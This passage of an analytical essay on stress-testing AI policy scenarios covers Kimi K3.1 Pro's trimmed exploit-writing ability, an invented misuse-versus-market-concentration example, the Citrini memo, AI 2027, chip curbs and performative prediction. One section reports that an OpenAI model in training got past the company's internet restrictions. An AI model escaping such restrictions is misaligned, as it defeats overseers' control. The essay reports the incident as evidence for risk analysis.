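In October Moonshot announced a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. At that level, it gives customers a serious alternative to the American suppliers.

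The hacking ability had grown along with the coding ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the growth to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model by asking it to write exploits that would run an attacker's code through recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

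| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The models had three attempts at each task. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would need four or five attempts to match what the version without the removal does in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the released model may never solve some of them, but an attacker who can make a few more attempts probably loses little. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

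Moonshot defends the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes its statement that it aims not to publish weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Comparison with closed models is a weak standard for a stress test, because the same ability is more dangerous in a model that runs without supervision. The standard also loosens every time a closed model improves.

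Two other arguments are better. Moonshot points out that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. DeepSeek's model also already scored higher, so a criminal who wants a free hacking tool gains little from Kimi. But every developer of open models can make this second argument by pointing to another developer's model, and if they all do, the risk can still grow.

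A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which expected their release about two weeks after launch. That delay is much shorter than the median of 87 days that Moody's gives for a firm to fix half of its exploited flaws.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A ministry wants to know how releasing a new model would affect cybercrime and the market for AI of that quality. Without the model, it expects 100 attackers to make five attempts each per year. It expects 5% of the attempts to succeed and each success to do $2 million of damage. The misuse formula multiplies these four numbers, which gives expected damage of $50 million a year.

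| | Restricted release | Paid, monitored access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker | 5.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% | 7.5% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Harm compared with no release | × 1.1 | × 2.16 | × 6 |
| Yearly harm | $55 million | $108 million | $300 million |
| Suppliers' market shares | 70, 20, 10 | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 25, 20, 15, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
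| HHI, the concentration index | 5,400 | 3,000 | 1,650 |

Restricted release adds a little harm because approved users can lose their passwords or take bribes. The list of suppliers is longer under open weights because several companies host the same model and compete on price.

Before looking at the results, the ministry sets limits of $150 million a year on harm and 4,000 on the HHI. It then applies two shocks, one that doubles the number of attackers and one that merges the two largest suppliers.

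| | Restricted release | Paid, monitored access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | $55 million, **5,400** | $108 million, 3,000 | **$300 million**, 1,650 |
| Attackers double | $110 million, **5,400** | **$216 million**, 3,000 | **$600 million**, 1,650 |
| Two largest suppliers merge | $55 million, **8,200** | $108 million, **5,400** | **$300 million**, 2,650 |

Bold figures exceed a limit. Only paid access passes before the shocks, and each shock makes it fail a different limit. If both shocks happened in the same year, paid access would be the only option to fail both limits, at $216 million and 5,400. A compromise can be close to both limits, so the ministry should check how far below the limits it is as well as whether it passes.

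Paid access stays within the misuse limit as long as the number of attackers rises by no more than 39%. It stays within the concentration limit after any merger involving the smallest supplier, since such a merger raises the index to at most 3,800. A merger between any two of the other three suppliers would push the index over the limit.

### Which assumptions decide the result

With these limits, a release fails on misuse if it more than triples harm, from $50 million to over $150 million. If the number of attackers doubles, the threshold falls to 1.5 times. The multipliers for paid access (2.16) and open weights (6) are both uncertain enough that their true values could be on the other side of one of these thresholds.

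| Change to one assumption | Effect |
|---|---|
| Open weights multiply harm by 2.5 instead of 6 | Open weights pass at $125 million and also survive the merger, but fail if attackers double |
| Paid access multiplies harm by 3.5 instead of 2.16 | Nothing passes, even without a shock |
| The misuse limit is $220 million | Paid access survives the doubling of attackers but not the merger |
| The HHI limit is 1,800 | Nothing passes, even without a shock |
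| The HHI limit is 5,500 | Restricted release and paid access both pass at first; restricted release then survives the doubling of attackers, and paid access survives the merger |

The multiplier for open weights is worth the most research. SaferAI estimates that small-firm ransomware does about 2.5 times the harm with late-2025 AI and nearly 6 times with AI that saturates its benchmarks. Open release goes from passing to failing between those two values, although the estimates cover only one crime.

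The paid-access multiplier depends on how well monitoring works. If jailbreaks were common enough to give paying criminals everything that open weights would, harm would approach $300 million, although the market would still be more concentrated than under open release.

The limit on concentration is mostly a political choice. Under the US threshold of 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, only open weights would pass the market power test. A ministry that sets the limit at 4,000 accepts a market as concentrated as one with two and a half equal firms, and it should be able to explain why.

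Time can matter more than any of these figures. Restricted release does little against misuse once criminals can get an equally good model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Suppose that the restriction holds for *t* months of a year, after which someone publishes an equivalent model and harm runs at the open-weights rate. The year's harm, in millions of dollars, is

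55 × *t*/12 + 300 × (12 − *t*)/12

Harm stays within $150 million only if the restriction holds for at least a little over seven months. It reaches about $178 million if the restriction fails after six months, and $55 million if it lasts the whole year. The range that Anthropic gave for its rivals' progress includes times both shorter and longer than that threshold.

Giving defenders access can also reduce harm. If approved software companies used a restricted model to fix widely used programs, and the chance of a successful attack fell from 5% to 4%, harm would be $44 million, less than if nobody had released the model. Open weights would give many more defenders the same tools, but to bring harm down to the limit, those defenders would have to cut the attackers' chance of success from 7.5% to 3.75% before the attackers had made much use of the model.

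The market test can miss a customer's loss of access to the best model, whatever limit is set on the HHI. Suppose the largest supplier refuses to serve a European bank under the restricted release. The bank can then buy only from the suppliers with 20% and 10%, so its own market has shares of two-thirds and one-third and an HHI of about 5,560, close to the 5,400 for the whole market. The ministry should therefore also count how many suppliers of adequate quality would sell to each important customer.

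For open weights, the index of 1,650 understates the risk if all seven hosts rent servers with one company's chips. The HHI for chips would then be 10,000, and a chip shortage would affect all seven at once. But a merger does less damage than the index suggests, because a customer with its own copy of the model and its own servers can keep using it whatever the merged company decides.

### Why the two measures should stay separate

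A ministry will be tempted to combine the two results for each option, for example by dividing each result by its limit and adding the two fractions. An option exactly on both limits would then score 2.

| | Restricted release | Paid, monitored access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0.37 + 1.35 = 1.72 | 0.72 + 0.75 = 1.47 | 2.00 + 0.41 = 2.41 |
| Attackers double | 0.73 + 1.35 = 2.08 | 1.44 + 0.75 = 2.19 | 4.00 + 0.41 = 4.41 |

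Without a shock, restricted release scores below 2 and so seems to pass, because its low misuse offsets a concentration level 35% over the limit. When the number of attackers doubles, it even ranks ahead of paid access. Adding the fractions also makes 1,000 points on the index count the same as $37.5 million of cybercrime a year. Nobody has evidence for that exchange rate, and it would change whenever the ministry revised either limit.

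The people harmed differ too. A hospital that loses its records to ransomware gets nothing back because another customer pays less for AI.

Adding the measures also assumes that the two harms don't affect each other. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that harms from AI, including cyberattacks and concentrated power, could interact and do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to study, but the invented example does contain one clear interaction.

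Suppose that hijacking an AI service would do $1 billion of damage if it reached every customer in the market. Under paid access, an attacker who hijacks the largest supplier reaches 40% of them and does $400 million of damage. After the merger the largest supplier has 70%, and if it moves all its customers onto one system, the same attack does $700 million of damage. In the test above, the merger raised the index but left the harm from misuse at $108 million. The ministry should run every market shock through the misuse calculation as well, and look at the worst single attack along with the yearly average.

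## How a scenario changes the path it describes

In the invented example, the merger left the attackers, the AI models and the law as they were. In reality, mergers and disasters make people act, and so do published warnings about them, and what people do changes the path that the analyst is testing. This scenario feedback works through three channels:

- Readers respond to a published scenario. Investors might sell shares, or a government might speed up its AI programme.
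- Organisations respond to what a test finds. A developer might stop training a model that turns out to be unsafe.
- The assumed shock changes what follows it inside the scenario. If the analyst assumes that a government cuts off a developer's chips, the developer's models can't keep improving on the original schedule.

People who read a scenario, and organisations tested against it, change real events when they respond to it. An assumed shock can also invalidate a test that nobody reads, because the rest of the scenario's path no longer makes sense once the shock has happened.

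### The Citrini memo

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a memo written as if in June 2028. The firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. US unemployment reaches 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index falls 38%, and people who once had good salaries default on their mortgages.

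The memo also describes the loss of market power. Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* recounts the scenario, in which coding agents make it so cheap to launch a delivery app that dozens of rivals lure drivers away from DoorDash, whose profit margins fall to almost nothing.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Software shares lost 3.8%, and IBM fell 13.2%, its worst day since the technology crash of 2000, as Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, reports. The fall had at least three possible causes:

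- President Trump had announced a new 10% tariff on Friday, after the Supreme Court ruled his earlier tariffs illegal, and raised it to 15% on Saturday.
- Citrini's memo had gone viral.
- Anthropic had publicised Claude Code's ability to modernise old software, which is part of IBM's business. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* relays a CNBC report linking this news to IBM's fall.

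The timing is evidence against tariffs as the main cause. Edwards (2026), in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up*, reported that S&P 500 futures were down only 0.22% early on Monday, when investors already knew about the 15% rate. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, wrote that day that the index opened roughly flat and briefly rose, then fell as worries about AI spread from software to financial shares. But the timing can't separate the effect of the memo from that of Anthropic's news.

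The best evidence that the memo affected share prices is which shares fell. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reports that Uber, DoorDash, Mastercard and Visa, all of which Citrini had named, soon dropped. News about modernising old code would not easily explain why investors sold shares in a food delivery company.

### What an event study can and cannot separate

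Economists usually approach such questions with an event study, which compares a share's movement around some news with its normal movement:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × benchmark return)

The analyst estimates *α* and *β* from the months before the news appeared. If a share normally moves one-for-one with its benchmark (*α* = 0, *β* = 1) and falls 8% on a day when the benchmark falls 3%, its abnormal return is −5%.

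Nobody seems to have published an event study of the memo itself. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) comes closest, with a study of Anthropic's code-modernisation news that covers 31 companies and uses seven large software and infrastructure companies as its benchmark.

| Companies | Abnormal return, 23–25 February | Abnormal return, 24–25 February | Implied for 23 February |
|---|---|---|---|
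| 8 that service old computer systems | −6.4% | −0.9% | −5.5% |
| 16 financial firms that rely on such systems | −2.6% | +0.3% | −2.9% |

Subtracting the second column from the first shows that nearly all the losses came on the Monday, when investors were reacting to the tariffs, the memo and Anthropic's news at once. The benchmark should remove some of the tariff effect, because tariffs move most shares. It is less reliable for measuring the memo's effect, because the memo also threatened software companies like those in the benchmark. If the memo pushed the benchmark down, the other firms' abnormal losses would understate that effect.

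A better study would compare the companies Citrini named with similar ones it left out, but even that would not show that a memo can move prices in calm times. Krugman notes that the memo contained no news, says only that it "may have played a role", and argues that investors were already on edge. According to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*, Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, also told Bloomberg that the market was "jumpy" and said he would not have published the memo for free if he had expected shares to move.

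The effect on the wider economy was probably small. Edwards cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10% fall in share prices, lasting through the second quarter, would cut US growth in 2026 by about half a percentage point. If the effect is proportional, the memo would have cut growth by about 0.05 points even if it had caused all of Monday's 1% fall and prices had stayed down.

### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

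Two days after the memo, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by Frank Flight. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises his findings that advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier and that survey data on daily AI use at work showed little sign of imminent job losses. These figures are good evidence against a collapse in early 2026, but they can't rule one out in 2028.

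Flight's arguments about feedback are stronger. If companies tried to replace office workers as fast as Citrini imagined, they would need far more computing power, and its price would rise. Once AI cost more than the worker for a given task, companies would stop replacing people. Flight also argues that productivity gains lower prices, so consumers can afford more. Citrini's spiral would continue only if no such effects slowed it. PYMNTS adds that, based on history, unemployment above 10% would prompt government spending or easier monetary policy, and that Citrini's memo includes little discussion of either.

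These objections may not rule out a milder version of the story. Lichtenberg reports that some commentators pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period of British industrialisation in which output per person grew while wages stagnated.

The memo seems to have changed share prices for a while, but there is no sign that it changed what AI developers built.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, could affect AI development more directly, because its readers include people who make AI policy. In the story, the United States and China race to build ever more capable AI. The race continues and humans lose control in one ending, while the United States slows down in the other.

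Critics worry that a scenario warning of an AI race encourages that race. An official who believes the leading country will soon be able to dominate its rival has a reason to hurry, and an investor who believes this has a reason to fund the leading company. The opposite view is that people who can picture the disaster are more willing to pay to prevent it. A scenario could have both effects, even on the same reader.

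The evidence for the first view is mostly anecdotal. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, US vice-president JD Vance said he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Critics fear this reasoning, but Vance could easily have reached it without the scenario. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had alarmed American investors in January 2025.

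The evidence that scenarios slow development is no better. The AI Futures Project changed its own policy priorities after writing a scenario, but its staff do not build the models. OpenAI's slowdowns in 2026 are better documented, but they followed incidents with its own models. When it slowed training in August, its main rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. A fictional disaster seems less likely to slow a competitor than evidence from real incidents, which did not slow Anthropic.

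Nobody appears to have measured whether any government or company changed a decision because of *AI 2027*. Analysts still can't isolate the effect of Citrini's memo on share prices, which are public and change by the second. Decisions about AI programmes are harder to study because they are fewer and often secret. I suspect a single scenario has little effect on the pace of AI in either direction and more effect on which choices officials think they have, such as beating China or agreeing limits with it.

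### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

An incident at OpenAI is better evidence that a finding can change a company's plans. On 20 September 2026, one of its models in training got past the company's internet restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences with further simulated attacks. The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI had decided not to resume training that model.

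OpenAI's safety case for this work, an evidence-based argument that the risks were acceptable, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Reviewers using Janssen's procedure for testing strategies would now have to mark that assumption "contradicted".

This failure was an accident during training, so it doesn't show that a planned stress test would have had the same effect. A company can dismiss an outsider's hypothetical failure as far-fetched much more easily than it can ignore a real one in its own systems.

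OpenAI had already slowed down in the summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the company as saying it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

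The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If task lengths double every three months and all progress stopped for those 25 days, OpenAI's best model would afterwards handle tasks about 17% shorter than it otherwise would have. The September pause alone would make them about 8% shorter. The true delay was probably shorter because the company could continue its other research, though it might be longer if the largest run stayed on hold for months.

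Even a long delay at one company may barely slow the frontier, which depends on whichever developer is ahead. Axios expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have different release schedules, and both were preparing to go public. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that does not, so a safety finding can also change who holds market power.

The lasting changes may matter more than the lost weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a model needs a review before staff can use it and another before release. If a longer release review means that staff get a model long before the public, the gap between internal and public models grows, and insiders have more scope for misuse.

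Companies also respond by changing the model itself, as Moonshot did when it took hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. An analyst who had tested a version trained on that material would have assessed a model that Moonshot never released.

### A chip cut and the capability path

An analyst might assume that a government cuts off chips to a group of developers but keep the original forecast of their models' capabilities. If the loss of chips slows those developers, the test will overstate what their models can do, and therefore both the help available to criminals and the competition in the market. The size of the slowdown depends on how heavily progress relies on computing power.

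Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, which had used such centres to get around the ban on importing advanced chips. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the company who said Moonshot expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027.

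This estimate makes it possible to work out how strong the link would have to be. Suppose each major release needs the same amount of progress, and let *s* be the share of normal progress that continues after the cut. Then

months between releases = 6 / *s*

| Share of progress that continues | Months between major releases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7 |
| 75% | 8 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 33% | 18 |

Moonshot's estimate therefore implies that it would lose at least half of its usual rate of progress.

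That seems high. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December that better algorithms had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If a chip cut left algorithmic progress untouched, a developer would keep more than half its pace, and the gap between releases would stay under a year.

But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so fewer chips eventually mean fewer discoveries. A full cut would also take away computing power that Moonshot already uses, which is worse than stopping its growth. Together, these effects make a doubling believable.

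The forecast comes from an anonymous source and concerns a complete cut that may not happen. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and that officials will decide case by case. Moonshot is also trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

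The delay at Moonshot's rival Z.ai is weaker evidence than it looks. Z.ai missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model, and one of the Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The source expected the chip rule to push the launch into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the limits on distillation would matter sooner, because they affect the later stages of training that developers use for smaller updates. The limits on computing power would mostly affect the long initial training of flagship models.

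Chinese AI models have advanced despite years of export controls on chips, but those controls had large gaps, so this progress is little evidence of what tight controls would do. Liu (2026), in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, notes that Kimi K3 matched some of the best American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, performs like models three or four times that size. However, Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, could rent advanced chips abroad, and Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China within a few months.

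A chip cut should also delay some developers in the scenario more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. A delay for Moonshot raises the open-weight lag only if no other open developer fills the gap.

In the Transformation Economy path worked out earlier, open models are 6.75 months behind in February 2027 and can complete 20-hour tasks. If Moonshot were the leading open developer and a six-month delay added fully to that lag, open models would be 12.75 months behind and could complete tasks of about 11 hours. Companies that use open models as a fallback would have weaker tools, and so would criminals. If DeepSeek released an equally good model on Huawei chips, the delay would not weaken either group's tools.

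Chip shortages affect deployment sooner than capability. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions two days after launching Kimi K3 because, according to Liu, demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Mint argues that such shortages help explain why Chinese companies publish their weights, since foreign hosts with better chips can then run the models. A cut in chip supply could therefore slow a developer's progress while giving it more reason to release its weights, so a stress test that applied only the slowdown would understate misuse.

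### Price crashes and misuse disasters

The link from revenue to capability is harder to measure. A developer that earns less can buy less computing power, unless investors cover the difference. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also covers Kimi K3. It finds that after K3's release in July, shares in the Chinese developers Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%, respectively. Other major news broke during the same days, so K3 may not fully explain these falls.

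Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November and was still working on a model with about 3 trillion parameters. If lower share prices quickly cut off money for training, it should have struggled by the autumn. One company over four months is weak evidence, because developers may already have paid for their chips. Still, it suggests that a stress test should let a price crash reduce capability after a delay of perhaps a year, and then try a version in which the crash has no effect on capability.

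After a misuse disaster, new rules could arrive much faster. US lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed security incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A bill can take years or fail, but the executive branch moved far more quickly with its June order barring foreign users from Anthropic's newest models.

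That order changed who could use the models but did not make the models less capable. An analyst who assumes a serious AI-enabled attack should therefore change the assumptions about access first. If the government restricts sales but the developer keeps training, the company's internal models keep improving and the gap between them and what the public can use widens. A rule that stopped training would have a different effect, so the analyst needs to specify which kind of rule the government adopts.

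### Responses that prevent a scenario and responses that bring it about

People's responses to a scenario can make it less likely, as when a hospital reads about an AI outage and arranges a second supplier, or more likely, as when customers who expect one company to dominate all sign long contracts with it. Social scientists call these self-defeating and self-fulfilling prophecies, and the same scenario can prompt both kinds of response.

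| Scenario | A response that makes it less likely | A response that makes it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use an open model to attack hospitals | Hospitals fix their systems before the model's release | Criminals copy the method in the scenario |
| One supplier dominates the market | Governments pay for a second supplier | Customers sign up early with the expected winner |
| The United States and China race to build powerful AI | They agree limits and ways to check them | Each speeds up because it expects the other to |
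| Investors dump software shares | Software firms pay off debts | Investors sell before others can |

A response that prevents one harm can make another more likely, as when developers stop publishing weights for fear of criminals and leave customers with fewer suppliers. Citrini's memo could also have had mixed effects. Its co-author, Alap Shah, said it was meant to prevent anything like the events it described, but if it had scared lenders out of refinancing software companies, some of the defaults in the story might have come sooner. CHRO Association's *The Blog Post That Rattled Wall Street* reports that the commentator Rupak Ghose asked whether the "Citrini effect" is now a bigger threat to market stability than AI itself. A one-day fall of 1% does not support that, but several such stories could do more damage when investors are nervous.

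A scenario can be self-defeating, meaning that it prompts people to prevent the outcome it describes. Suppose a government publishes a scenario in which its hospitals lose their only AI supplier, and the hospitals respond by arranging backups. When the supplier fails two years later, patients notice little. Comparing the scenario with events would show that the crisis did not occur, even though the warning was sound and helped prevent it.

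A useless warning can leave much the same record as an effective one, because the crisis might not have happened anyway. Suppose a crisis has a 20% chance of happening, and an effective warning would cut that to 5%. Before the outcome is known, an observer thinks the warning is equally likely to be effective or useless. If the crisis does not happen, the observer should raise the probability that the warning was effective only from 50% to 54%, because no crisis was likely either way (95% with an effective warning, 80% with a useless one). If the crisis does happen, that probability falls to 20%.

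If the US economy is healthy in June 2028, Shah could say the memo helped people prepare, and Flight could say the crisis was never plausible. To choose between these explanations, an observer would need to know what companies and officials did after reading the memo, and whether any of it would have stopped the spiral.

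## Designing tests that allow for the feedback

It is hard to tell afterwards why a scenario did not happen, but a test designer can decide beforehand how to treat people's responses to the test. One option is to include the expected response in the published figure, so that the figure is still right after people act on it.

### A figure that stays true once people have read it

Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast can, in principle, account for people's reactions to it and still be correct. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about forecasts of social events such as price changes, and Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

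Suppose a pollster knows how the vote would respond to any published figure from 0% to 100%. If the pollster publishes 0%, the result cannot be lower than the figure, and at 100% it cannot be higher. As long as the response has no sudden jumps, at least one figure in that range must equal the result it produces, so the pollster can publish a forecast that comes true.

The proof shows that such a figure exists but not how to find it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies an obvious method, which is to make a prediction, see what happens and revise it. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate that makes default more likely. The paper deals with statistical models that organisations retrain on new data, but the same mathematics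 covers a single published figure.

In the invented example, paid access to a model led to $108 million of harm a year. Suppose that every $1 million in the published figure prompts precautions that prevent $0.5 million of harm. In millions of dollars,

harm = 108 − 0.5 × published figure

If the ministry publishes a figure of $108 million, harm falls to $54 million. If it then publishes $54 million, people relax and harm rises to $81 million. Publishing $81 million brings harm to $67.5 million. The figures settle at $72 million, because publishing that figure leads to harm of 108 − 0.5 × 72 = 72. Each revision halves the distance to $72 million, so six revisions bring the figure within $1 million of it.

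Publishing a large estimate could also increase the harm. If it persuades developers that rivals are ahead, they may rush out models with weaker safeguards. If every published $1 million adds $0.5 million of harm, successive estimates rise from $108 million to $162 million, $189 million and $202.5 million, and level off at $216 million, twice the original.

Revision works in both cases because each published $1 million changes harm by less than $1 million. Suppose instead that each published $1 million prevents $1.2 million of harm. A self-consistent figure still exists, at about $49 million, but revision doesn't reach it. Publishing $108 million would prevent all the harm, so the ministry would next publish zero, and harm would return to $108 million. Starting close to the self-consistent figure doesn't help, because each revision lands slightly further from it, going from $50 million to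 $48 million, then $50.4 million, then $47.5 million. If each published $1 million adds $1.2 million of harm, no self-consistent figure exists and harm grows with every round.

Perdomo and colleagues proved the general condition. Repeated revision settles on one stable prediction if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Here *ε* is the most that outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the prediction. The other two symbols describe the penalty for being wrong. *γ* is the least that the penalty curve bends, and *β* is the fastest that its slope can change. If the penalty is the square of the error, both equal 2, so *ε* must be below 1, which is the one-for-one rule. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that revision is not guaranteed to settle if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

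Smaller steps can help. If the ministry moves only halfway towards the new result each time, the case that swung between 108 and zero becomes 108, 54, 48.6, 49.1. Smaller steps do not fix the case in which each published $1 million adds more than $1 million of harm.

A real path has dozens of linked variables, which makes the search much harder. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof that, when responses are strong, finding a stable prediction can be computationally intractable even though one exists.

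### Pass marks, exaggeration and accuracy

Pass marks can make it impossible for any published estimate to be correct. Suppose a ministry will block an open release if the published estimate of yearly harm is above $150 million. Open release would do $300 million of harm a year and restricted release $55 million. Any estimate above the limit therefore leads to $55 million of harm, and any other estimate leads to $300 million. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which repeated revision makes the estimate alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The 1954 proof does not apply, because actual harm jumps when the published estimate crosses the limit.

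*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* describes a recent way around this problem. A forecaster revises predictions with a suitable learning method, then picks one of the past predictions at random. On average, no single fixed prediction would have done noticeably better. That may suit a company that makes thousands of predictions a day, but a ministry can hardly choose its cybercrime estimate at random. It can instead publish two statements that remain true whatever it decides: an estimated $300 million if it allows open release, and $55 million if it blocks it.

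Publishing an accurate figure can also increase harm. In the racing case, a published figure of 216 comes true, but harm would be only 108 if the ministry published nothing. In the case where people take precautions, harm is lowest when the published figure is highest. A ministry that published 200 would cut harm to 8, so it has a reason to exaggerate. This would work until people noticed, and then they would probably respond less to the next warning.

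Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. In a coin-toss example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added here, an event has a 70% chance of happening, plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% is stable, meaning that the event then has a 72.2% chance of happening. A forecast of 75% raises the chance only to 72.5%, yet its average squared error is lower (0.2000 against 0.2006) because the event has become easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some cases the only stable prediction has the largest error of all.

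### The climate-finance loop

Climate finance has gone furthest in building responses into scenarios. Many central banks test banks against scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. The scenarios come from large computer models of energy, the economy and emissions. Battiston, Monasterolo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accounting for finance is key for climate mitigation pathways* that these models assume firms can always get unlimited finance at no cost. But investors charge more to firms they consider risky, and may judge that risk partly from the scenarios.

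A reassuring scenario can make its own outcome less likely. In an "orderly" transition, governments introduce climate policies early and predictably. Investors may conclude that coal companies will have time to adapt and are only slightly riskier than wind companies, and so move too little money into clean energy to pay for the transition that the scenario assumes. A "disorderly" scenario, with a sudden and strict carbon price, can have the opposite effect, because investors who fear it move their money early. Battiston and colleagues compare this to making building owners consider fires in order to prevent them.

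Their method links two models in a loop:

1. A climate model produces a scenario, including a carbon price and the output of each energy technology.
2. A financial model works out how risky each type of firm looks to investors, given how far they believe the policy, and what interest rate they would charge.
3. The climate model recalculates the scenario with those interest rates.
4. The analyst repeats the steps.

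Suppose the first scenario needs $100 billion a year for clean energy, but at the interest rates it implies, investors would provide only $70 billion. The second version therefore starts more slowly and needs a steeper change later to meet the same climate target. Investors then see more risk in coal and provide $85 billion for clean energy. The analyst can stop revising when investors would provide as much money as the scenario needs.

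The loop can change how a scenario should be classified. If governments act at once but investors doubt them, the transition comes late and suddenly, so a scenario labelled orderly becomes disorderly. If governments act late but investors move early, a scenario labelled disorderly can become orderly. INSPIRE's *Enhanced scenarios for climate stress-tests*, a 2024 briefing by two of the same researchers, warns that leaving out the loop risks an "illusion of control". A central bank could believe that the transition is on course because its scenario assumes investments that investors are not making.

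The 2021 paper illustrates these results with stylised curves, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be. Investors' belief in the policy, an input to the financial model, is hard to measure. Battiston and colleagues also note that investors try to guess one another's next move and can all change their minds at once. A sudden shift like that prevents a self-consistent figure from existing.

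### An AI version and its missing links

An AI version would start with a path of yearly figures for capability, access, use and market shares, like the Transformation Economy example. A second model would estimate how people respond to that path. Their decisions would change funding, chip supply, release terms and defences, so the analyst would then recalculate the path.

The climate loop has one main group of responders, investors, and one main signal, the interest rate, which lenders set every day. An AI loop has at least five groups with different aims, and no single price connects them. Data are also missing for most of the links.

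| Link | What the analyst needs to know | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
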